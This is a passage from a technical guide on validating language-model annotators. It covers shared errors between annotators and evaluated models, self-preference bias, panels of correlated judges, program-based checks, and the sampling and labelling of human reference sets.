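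| Only the evaluated model right (false alarms) | 40 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 160 | 60 |
| Same wrong answer (misses) | 96 | 36 |
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Reported accuracy | 65.6% | 79.6% |

The weaker model makes many errors that the annotator can share, so the annotator accepts more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones. The stronger model makes few such errors, but it is often right where the annotator is wrong. The annotator's labels therefore show a gap of 14 points between models that are really 30 points apart. If the annotator never gave the same wrong answer as either model, it would understate both scores, at 56% for the weaker model and 76% for the stronger. The weaker model's score is thus inflated only because of shared errors, while the stronger model's score is too low because it shares too few of the annotator's errors.

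In practice, an annotator sees the answer before judging it and may recognise a right answer that it could not have produced. Goel and colleagues tested this arrangement by having nine annotators mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the reference answers. Annotators gave higher scores to models whose errors were more similar to their own, as measured by CAPA on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the annotator.

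In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%). Multiple-choice scores are an imperfect control for accuracy because they don't measure whether the written answers were correct. Still, this reversal is hard to explain without some bias towards similar models.

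The size of the error depends on the pair of models, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating the annotator separately for each evaluated model.

### What newer studies add

More accurate models may make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. Faulty reference answers may contribute to the trend, since accurate models will tend to be marked wrong on the same questions when the reference is wrong, but the 350-model study found the same pattern in two other sets of results.

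More recent models also show signs of shared error. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on programming tasks, and found 104 nonexistent software packages that all five models referred to. A model that invents a name would not necessarily accept it in another model's output, but the overlap is a good reason not to rely on any of the five to check the others for this failure, especially as a program can look the names up in the official registries. Annotators repeat each other's errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8% of another annotator's wrong verdicts on medical answers, against a baseline of 27.5%.

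Many teams choose an annotator from a different company to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether this works. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

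p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected if the errors are independent, and the rest comes from correlation. Dividing the result by p₁ gives the share of the evaluated model's false claims that the annotator would pass.

Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests. The next table applies these two correlations to a hypothetical evaluated model that accepts 20% of false claims.

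| Annotator | Error correlation | False claims both accept | Sensitivity, all false claims | Sensitivity, the evaluated model's false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 80% |
| Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% | 80% | 51% |
| Different family | 0.26 | 8.2% | 80% | 59% |
| Same family, more accurate | 0.36 | 6.3% | 90% | 68% |

Using an annotator from a different model family helps, but a more accurate annotator from the same family helps more in this example. Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in their data. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them by one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models share a family is a poor guide to how often both will accept a false claim.

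These figures come from probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The models' written verdicts had a similar average error correlation (0.25, against 0.28 for the probes). The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text the other wrote.

The team can detect some shared errors without known answers by giving both models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as a claim that 61 is less than 72 and a claim that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims in 6 of 100 pairs, they share an error on at least 6% of the false claims. The true share could be higher, because this test misses pairs in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A low result is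 therefore no evidence that the annotator is safe to use.

Tieman and Markou tested whether similarities in models' ordinary writing predict shared errors. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the association was modest (an average correlation of −0.22 after controls). Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure. The method could help narrow a list of candidate annotators, but it is too weak to replace a test on the evaluated model's errors.

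### Preferring its own text

Self-preference means that an annotator rates its own text more favourably than the text deserves. It differs from shared error but is easily confused with it, because an annotator that picks its own wrong answer may be favouring its style or failing to detect the mistake.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control to isolate self-preference. They took cases where an annotator had to choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one from another model. They then replaced the annotator's answer with a different model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the annotator chose the replacement than its own answer. They counted only this difference as self-preference.

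On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 65% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 42% to other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 23 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained after the control, and about half of the results for individual models and datasets were no longer statistically significant. On the general-knowledge test, however, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant self-preference.

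The other 89.6% still matters for measuring failure rates because it consists of votes the annotator would also have given to another model's bad answer, and so reflects errors it fails to recognise. Results were similar with only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the annotator. The study suggests that apparent self-preference is mostly poor error detection, at least in the older models that made up most of the test.

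Two studies of newer models found larger effects, but neither separates preference from error detection as directly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between their own answer and another of about equal quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a vote only if the model chose the same answer twice. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

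The result depends on whether the answers were equally good. Two other language models scored them, and Yang and colleagues treated answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. But the two scorers differed from each other by 0.54 points on average for the same answer. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification in about 80% of a deliberately difficult sample. Some apparent preferences may therefore be correct judgements of small differences. The negative results still show that a team can't assume every annotator favours itself.

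*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank that answer gets from seven other models. The eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes good answers doesn't appear biased just for ranking them highly.

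All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this bias. On 200 questions that the models ranked both ways, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The annotators must have been responding to something in the answers themselves, such as their style, length or content.

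The measured bias also depended on whether annotators scored or ranked the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other annotators did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A study that used only scores would have found that it was biased against its own answers. A strict annotator can give its own answers low scores and still rank them above everyone else's.

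These results don't contradict the control by Roytburg and colleagues. A model that holds a false medical belief may rank its own answer highly because it doesn't detect the error, and Ansari and colleagues would count this as self-preference. They also used other language models' judgments as the standard, because the physicians' review was not complete. An annotator that correctly ranked its own answer best would therefore look biased if the other models did not.

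Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model then scored all the sets out of seven. When the sets had no authorship labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for set quality and each annotator's strictness, and excluded two annotators whose scores varied too little to be informative. At least 81% of those two annotators' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. This fits the idea that style causes much of the preference in ordinary text, although choosing story elements is very different from answering medical questions.

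Annotators scored sets labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, by contrast, showing the names slightly reduced the bias. The results may differ because Ansari and colleagues showed model names, while Chae and colleagues told the annotator directly that the work was its own. Hiding authorship is a sensible precaution because it takes almost no effort, but it does not remove the effects of style and shared error.

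A laboratory that uses its own model to grade its other models could face both problems. In the medical study, models ranked answers from their own company 1.27 places higher than outside models did, though this average includes each model's ranking of itself. Overall agreement with human labels would not rule out such a bias, so the laboratory should report the annotator's sensitivity and specificity separately for its own models and for competitors' models.

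### Agreement with a model's description of itself

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about validating an annotator by comparing its labels with what the evaluated models report about themselves. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, such as how readily they refuse requests or add disclaimers, and grouped the results into five traits. Three other language models rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour on the same traits, and 151 people rated 300 of those samples. No language-model annotator rated models from its own company.

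For one trait, responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request), the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the language-model annotators' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the annotators' ratings remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the responses. A team that compared the self-descriptions only with the annotators' ratings would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

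Contreras calls this result suggestive. It appeared in only one of the five traits, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) without correction for the number of comparisons. The human averages were also noisier because people rated fewer samples, but allowing for measurement noise raised their correlation with the self-descriptions only to 0.26. On average across the five traits, annotators and people agreed reasonably well (0.51), while self-descriptions barely correlated with human ratings (0.09).

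The annotators and the human raters differed more clearly on verbosity. The annotators' ratings closely followed the number of words in a response (0.87), while the human ratings did so much less (0.44). The questionnaire defined verbosity by habits such as unnecessary preambles and disclaimers, so a long answer is not necessarily verbose. All three annotators could agree that a long answer was verbose while applying a different standard from the human raters.

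## Adding more models, or checks that use no model

When one annotator makes the same mistakes as the evaluated model, a team may ask several annotators to label each output and take the majority label. The argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, as long as each voter is right more often than not and they err independently. If each annotator labels 70% of outputs correctly, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time, but this gain can disappear if the annotators' errors are not independent.

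### Where panels work well

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a large benefit from panels in mathematics. Qwen3-235B made 12 attempts at each of 30 competition problems from 2024, and Liu compared several ways of choosing among the attempts. Its most common answer was right on 11 problems, and the attempt it scored highest was right on 9. Liu then had models from different companies solve each problem separately and chose their most common answer, which was right on 17 problems. Those were all the problems that any of Qwen3-235B's attempts had solved.

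This worked because there are many ways to get such a problem wrong, so when models make mistakes, they rarely give the same answer. The whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer on 60 competition problems, but it did on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

When annotators can only label outputs as faulty or sound, any two that mislabel an output must give it the same label, so their errors can vary even less. If the questions have short answers, a team can recover some of the benefit by having the panel answer the questions and comparing the evaluated model's answers with the panel's.

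### Nine models with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of annotators loses when its members make mistakes on the same items. Nine models from seven families (including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. This is much like checking a claim against a source. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference.

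Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of annotators and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula comes from survey sampling and gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the k correlated votes. This number is k when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1.

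On MNLI, the correlation r was 0.391, so the nine models had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if the models had the same error rates but voted independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, which it measured by disagreement among the human labellers. The last row of the table is for RewardBench, another test in which the models picked the better of two answers.

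| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 22 points short of the prediction on MNLI and 7 to 14 points short on the others. It did no better than its best member, although a team needs reference labels to identify that member.

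Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. All nine models gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and that label was correct for 290 of them (90.9%). If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been correct about 99.98% of the time. On another 22 items, every model was wrong, but the models split between the two wrong labels. With only one possible wrong label, those votes would have been unanimous too.

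More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Dawid-Skene, an established method, estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without reference labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy instead raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall. A third method, which gave less weight to models with correlated errors, closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

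Changing the panel or the prompt didn't help much either. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective votes on MNLI to 1.93, and asking the models to reason before answering reduced them to 1.94. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families. Five models provided about 90% of the effective votes that nine did, so there is little reason to use a large panel.

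The average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among the members' answers can be right if all of them are wrong. Chen studied 67 models from 21 providers. The models tested on open-ended mathematics questions all gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of questions, while a statistical model of their correlated errors predicted 2.3%.

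### Whether ambiguous items explain the result

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the reference label is a majority vote. A panel that chooses the second most popular human label may therefore have a defensible answer. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, no label got even half of the human votes.

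Some of the 22-point shortfall is therefore probably not error in any useful sense. But the correlation remains on clearer items. The panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. The models also shared a bias toward "contradiction" on MNLI. Contradictions made up 16.5% of the items, but the models wrongly chose that label in about half of the 51 cases where every model was wrong.

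Unanimity was more trustworthy on clear items. All nine models got only 5 of the 334 MNLI items with the least human disagreement wrong, about 1.5%. That error rate may be acceptable when half of all outputs contain a failure, but it would be a serious problem when only 2% do.

Kohli estimates that panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the models. The comparison has two weaknesses. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred, treating the labellers as interchangeable, instead of following the same ten people through all the items. The second weakness is that random mistakes make errors less correlated, so a careless panel can have more effective votes than a careful one. The human figures suggest that people repeat each other's mistakes less often than the models do, but they don't show that people make fewer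 mistakes.

### A different kind of annotator

If language models make the same mistakes because they work in similar ways, an annotator with a different design might not share those mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Like a classifier, a decision model returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no explanation. The researchers compared both with three language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five rated the same student essays, chatbot replies and other material, which people had already rated.

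The researchers took the 12 errors that Jev made with the most confidence on each of seven datasets with rating scales, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong rating. Independent errors would have produced 50.3%. That baseline is high because it accounts for tendencies such as rating everything strictly. It uses how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and correct rating.

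The Decider's result was 86.5%, against a baseline of 47.9%. Using more expensive models from the same three companies made little difference for Jev (94.8%) and a modest difference for the Decider (79.8%).

Errors made with high confidence are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models exceeded the baseline by about 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Confident errors still matter in practice, because a team that sends only uncertain cases to a second annotator would never check them.

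The researchers offer several explanations besides shared error. One is that the human annotators followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The essay raters, for instance, had trained on work by English learners in grades 8 to 12, while the models had only short descriptions such as "Some errors in grammar and usage." A model that compares a learner's essay with a native speaker's will rate it too low, and other models with the same instructions will probably do the same.

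In other cases, the reference may be wrong. Two of three human raters gave the top mark for factual accuracy to an answer stating that an SD card needs no power supply. Jev and all three language models marked it down, and the language models identified the false statement.

Disagreement among the raters is another possible explanation. Several people rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they were unanimous on only 10. But disagreement can't explain the results on a separate set of medical answers, where the physicians agreed with each other on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's verdict there 32 times out of 36, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

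The models may also have learned similar habits in training. The Decider's training code uses a model related to the OpenAI annotator to label some examples, and TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. The researchers can't separate these causes, but a team should try to. It can add a missing convention to the codebook, but it can't retrain a vendor's model.

Combining the annotators did little to improve accuracy. The median verdict of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single annotator. The researchers also let a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to one of these language models. This gained at most 2.7 points over the best single annotator, even when they used the reference labels to choose the confidence cutoff. But this method often cut the cost by more than half, which may be reason enough to use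 it.

### Agreement and disagreement in practice

Safety annotators can also be nearly unanimous and wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured its annotators' agreement on each output from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Average agreement was close to 1 for several of the harmful requests, yet the annotators consistently contradicted the human labels. The average of the annotators' scores also had no clear relationship with human ratings of harm.

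The researchers then measured how accurately one annotator labelled the outputs that all the others had mislabelled. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 17% in one case and from 59% to 30% in another. Part of this drop must come from outputs that are hard for any annotator. The sample also makes shared false alarms more likely, because another annotator had already flagged every output in it. The result therefore applies to the difficult outputs of a safety test, not to plain refusals.

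Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two annotators apply the same definition and give opposite labels, one of them is wrong, so a team can use a second annotator to choose outputs for people to read. Gorbett and colleagues show how much the benefit depends on overlap between the annotators' errors. Suppose the first annotator accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement exposes 90% of the second annotator's errors. If the first annotator accepts everything that the second wrongly accepts, disagreement exposes none of the second's errors. People therefore also need to read some of the outputs on which the annotators agree.

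Teams nonetheless often treat agreement as evidence of quality. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,000 real software vulnerabilities for testing how well models find them. For each one, a language model extracted the lines of code essential to it and the conditions that trigger it. To see whether the results depended on the choice of model, the researchers ran three models on the same 100 vulnerabilities and compared the 93 that all three completed. Two of the researchers judged each pair of models' descriptions consistent in 94% to 96% of cases. The lists of essential lines matched less well, with F1 scores of 68% to 74%.

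Sun and colleagues conclude that the extraction is consistent and of high quality. The comparison supports consistency for the general descriptions, but it can't establish high quality. All three models worked from the same public vulnerability records and code changes, so a misleading record could have led them to the same wrong account. The lists of lines give some evidence against high quality, because when three lists differ, at most one can be exactly right.

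A separate manual check provides much better evidence. Three people marked the essential lines for 100 vulnerabilities before seeing the model's lists, which contained 87.8% of the lines they had marked. This is a sound way to find omissions, but it doesn't count unnecessary lines the model added. The reviewers then read the model's triggering conditions and judged them correct for 98 of the 100 vulnerabilities. Seeing the model's answers may have inclined them to agree, but they had already worked through each vulnerability themselves. The check covered only GPT-5.3-codex, the model used for the main collection, so its results don't carry over to the other two models.

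### What a program can check

A program that looks up a record or runs a test can fail, but not because it learned the same falsehood as the evaluated model, so even a weak check is valuable. In the running example, the annotator misses 52 of 100 false claims, mostly because it shares a false belief with the evaluated model. Suppose a lookup catches only 30 of the 100, but catches claims that rest on the shared belief as often as others. It will find about 16 of the 52 that the annotator missed, while a second annotator that misses exactly the same claims as the first would find none.

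The 30 claims also partly test the annotator. We would expect it to have flagged about 14 of them, which would give an estimated sensitivity near 48% before anyone had labelled an output by hand. This estimate applies only to errors that a lookup can find, which may be easier or harder for the annotator to detect than other errors.

**Looking up citations.** A program can check whether a cited work exists and whether its title, authors and date match the official record, but not whether the work supports the claim. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because no catalogue is complete, so a person should check any citation the program can't find before labelling it "invented".

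The best evidence for lookups comes from software packages, which programs refer to by name much as articles cite sources. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports 104 nonexistent packages that all five of its models named. A vote among those models might have approved all 104, while a search of the official registries would have shown that they didn't exist. The search would no longer catch an invented name if someone later registered a package under it. Lookups also avoid many of the false alarms that models raise when they check citations from memory.

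A text search shows whether a quotation appears in its source. Sun and colleagues applied this check to code. They required the model to give the number and text of every line it extracted, and discarded any line that differed from the original in more than spacing. This removes invented lines but can't restore essential lines that the model left out.

The check would catch few of the errors Qian found, which were mostly real names from the wrong part of a report. In such cases it mainly helps by taking a reviewer directly to the passage, where the mistake is easier to see. The program should ignore differences in spacing, typography and capitalization, which accounted for most of the failed matches that Gun reported.

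**Running code.** If the output is a program, running it on tests shows whether it gives the expected results for those inputs. It may still fail on other inputs or contain a security flaw that no test covers. In Chen's study, which graded programming tasks by running the code, every model failed on the same 7.9% of tasks. No vote among their solutions could have produced a working program for those tasks, but the tests exposed the failures. The study doesn't show how many of the faulty programs an annotator would have approved by reading them.

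The tests have to come from a source other than the models being examined. If a language model misreads the task and writes both the program and the tests, the program may pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

**Comparing with a human-written answer.** A reference answer shows whether the output agrees with what a person wrote, but that person may have been wrong, and a good output may differ from the reference when a question has more than one acceptable answer. Still, *No Free Labels* showed that a correct reference answer can make up for much of what a model annotator doesn't know.

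The shared error can return, however, if a language model makes the comparison. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports tests that replaced the reference answers with different ones. When the new reference matched the annotators' beliefs, they judged against it almost as accurately as against the original, but their accuracy fell when it conflicted with those beliefs. They could evidently follow the instructions but tended to override a reference they disagreed with.

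*Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on its disagreements with human annotators in a sample of 50. In a related test of how models handle text that contradicts their knowledge, the newer GPT-5.2 declined most steeply of the models tested, so a stronger annotator may not solve the problem.

The risk of a wrong label is greatest when the evaluated model gives a false answer that the annotator would also give, because the annotator may then mark the output correct even when a correct reference contradicts it. For numbers, dates and multiple-choice answers, a program can compare the output with the reference instead. For longer answers, the team can first ask the annotator the questions without a reference and select those it gets wrong. The team can then show the annotator correct answers to those questions alongside the correct reference. If the annotator still marks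 them false, it is relying on its own answers rather than the reference.

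## Building a human-labelled reference sample

Lookups and tests cover only some kinds of failure, so people have to label a sample of outputs for the others. The team has to decide which outputs to draw and how many, who labels them, what the labellers see and how to settle disputes. A poor choice on any of these can hide the misses the sample is meant to find.

### Which outputs to draw

The outputs should come from the current version of the evaluated model, responding to the kinds of request the measurement covers. In the running example, examples borrowed from elsewhere would have given an estimated sensitivity of 80% for an annotator that caught only 48% of the evaluated model's false claims. The team should also use separate outputs for improving the annotator's prompt and for testing the annotator.

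The sample has to include outputs that the annotator did not flag, because these contain all the problems it missed. Reading only the flagged outputs gives the annotator's precision but not its miss rate. Teams are tempted to skip the unflagged outputs because nearly all of them are sound.

A keyword search can miss most of the relevant posts even when under 2% of the posts it passes over are relevant. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 931,640 Reddit posts for actions against AI systems, such as blocking the programs that collect training data. Keywords matched 23,913 posts, and GPT-5.4-mini judged that 3,312 of them described an action. The researchers then ran the model on 2,000 random unmatched posts, and it found 31 more actions. At that rate, the roughly 908,000 unmatched posts would contain about 14,000 actions, and the keyword search would have caught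 only about 19% of the total. Because the same model labelled the 2,000 posts, this check can't reveal actions that the model fails to recognise.

### How many outputs it takes to find misses

Standard sample-size formulas can mislead a team because they are designed for estimating a rate, not an annotator's sensitivity. In another part of their study, on toxic posts, Zhang and colleagues used such a formula to choose a sample of 384 posts from general AI communities, enough to estimate any percentage to within five points. But people judged only 7 of the posts toxic, and the annotator caught 5 of those, so its sensitivity was 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 96%.

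The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many outputs in the sample actually contain a failure. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 such outputs. A random sample would need about 600 outputs to include that many if 10% of outputs contain a failure, and about 3,000 if 2% do.

The cost rises further when almost all outputs are sound. Suppose people confirm that 200 of the annotator's flags are real failures, and 100,000 outputs remain unflagged. The team reads 300 of the unflagged outputs at random and finds no misses. If m is the share of unflagged outputs that are misses, the chance of this result is

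(1 − m)^300

The chance falls to 5% when m is about 1%, so 1% is the (one-sided) 95% upper limit on the share of misses. That sounds low, but 1% of 100,000 outputs is 1,000 misses. The sensitivity could then be as low as

200 / (200 + 1,000) = 17%

The annotator may have caught every failure or only one in six. For larger samples, the upper limit on the share of misses is still about 3 divided by the number of outputs read.

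| Unflagged outputs read, with no miss found | Upper limit on misses among 100,000 | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 1,500 | 200 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 50 | 80% |

Reading 6,000 outputs at one minute each takes 100 hours, and even a good annotator may not get the result in the last row. An annotator that has missed only 10 failures has a sensitivity of 95%, but there is a 46% chance that the sample includes at least one of those 10. Finding one would reduce the lowest sensitivity from 80% to about 72%.

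### Drawing more outputs where misses are likely

A team can find more misses for the same effort through stratified sampling, which divides the outputs into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 unflagged outputs look suspicious, perhaps because a lookup failed or a second annotator flagged them. Unknown to the team, 200 of the suspicious outputs are misses, as are 50 of the other 98,000.

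A simple random sample of 600 unflagged outputs would contain one or two misses on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. If the team instead reads 300 suspicious outputs and 300 others, it can expect to find about 30 misses in the first group and probably none in the second.

The team then has to allow for having read a much larger share of the suspicious group. Each output counts for the size of its group divided by the number read from that group:

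estimated misses = 30 × (2,000 / 300) + 0 × (98,000 / 300) = 200

With 200 confirmed flags, the estimated sensitivity is 50%, close to the true 44%. Without the weights, scaling up from 30 misses in 600 outputs would give 5,000 misses in 100,000 and an estimated sensitivity of 4%.

Stratified sampling can't easily show that an annotator misses little, though it is good at showing that one misses a lot. Even with 300 of its outputs sampled, the larger group could still contain about 980 misses. Each miss found in that sample would count as 327, so finding just one would cut the estimated sensitivity from 50% to 28%.

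The groups shouldn't depend only on other models' labels. A second annotator that misses the same errors will leave them in the larger group, where the team reads few outputs. The team can more safely choose which outputs to read a larger share of by topic, by failed lookups, or by whether the annotator itself answers the question wrongly.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also uses models to choose the sample. It draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the annotator's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. People then label that sample. On 15 datasets, the average error in the estimated agreement between the annotator and people was 18.7% lower than with a single random sample.

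That saving is useful when experts are expensive, but the method assumes that a sample with typical agreement between models will also have typical agreement between the annotator and people. Agreement between models doesn't reveal the errors they all share. The method also estimates overall agreement on graded scores, and even a good estimate doesn't show how many failures the annotator misses.

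### Who labels the outputs

Labellers need to know enough to recognise the failure, which can make labelling expensive. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists.

Careless labelling is especially harmful when misses are rare. If labellers read 6,000 unflagged outputs that contain no failures but wrongly mark 1% of them as failures, they will report 60 misses, which would suggest 1,000 misses among 100,000 outputs. A second person should therefore read every apparent miss before it is counted.

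At least two people should also label some of the same outputs independently, so the team can measure how often they disagree. For the toxic posts, Zhang and colleagues used three members of their own team, each with at least three years' experience in the subject. Before discussion, their agreement on posts from communities devoted to arguing about AI was still only moderately high (a kappa of 0.69).

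### Why labellers should not see the annotator's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the seemingly efficient approach of having people review the annotator's labels and correct the mistakes. The preregistered experiment had 410 online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations.

The workers labelled quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 New York quotes and chose from 20 labels, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some workers labelled the quotes unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

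| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the workers' and GPT-4's labels | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 score | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote (GPT-4's suggestions) | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the people supplying the reference labels had seen its suggestions. The change in the reference labels would also have affected any study that used them, since one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated became one of the more common.

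Workers took longer when they reviewed suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. They also felt more confident. They did about as well as the unaided group on questions testing their understanding of the task, so they had not just stopped reading. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce the overlap.

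The task was subjective, and unaided workers often disagreed about it, so experts looking for clear errors might be harder to sway. The experiment also can't show that the unaided labels were better. But even good labels can't be used to test the annotator if they depend on it.

In the running example, the annotator catches 48 of 100 false claims and misses 52. Suppose reviewers see its labels and correct only half of the misses. The reference labels will then include 48 + 26 = 74 false claims, and the annotator's measured sensitivity will be 48/74, or 65%, instead of the true 48%.

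Labellers should also receive flagged and unflagged outputs in random order, with nothing to show which is which. If the team wants them to consider the annotator's reasons, it can show these after they have recorded their own labels, and keep both the original and any revised labels.

### Settling disputes

Zhang and colleagues' three labellers worked independently, then met to discuss the posts they had labelled differently. A team should calculate agreement before such a meeting, because afterwards the figure mostly reflects the discussion. Whoever settles a dispute should not see the annotator's label, and that label should never be used to settle it. If the labellers still disagree because the codebook allows more than one answer, the team can mark the output as ambiguous and report a range.

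Teams often reread the outputs on which the annotator contradicts the human label, since the person may have been wrong. If they reread only those, every correction will make the annotator look more accurate, and the outputs that both wrongly passed will keep their wrong labels. The team should also have someone reread a random sample of the outputs on which the person and the annotator agreed.

### Comparing labels one output at a time

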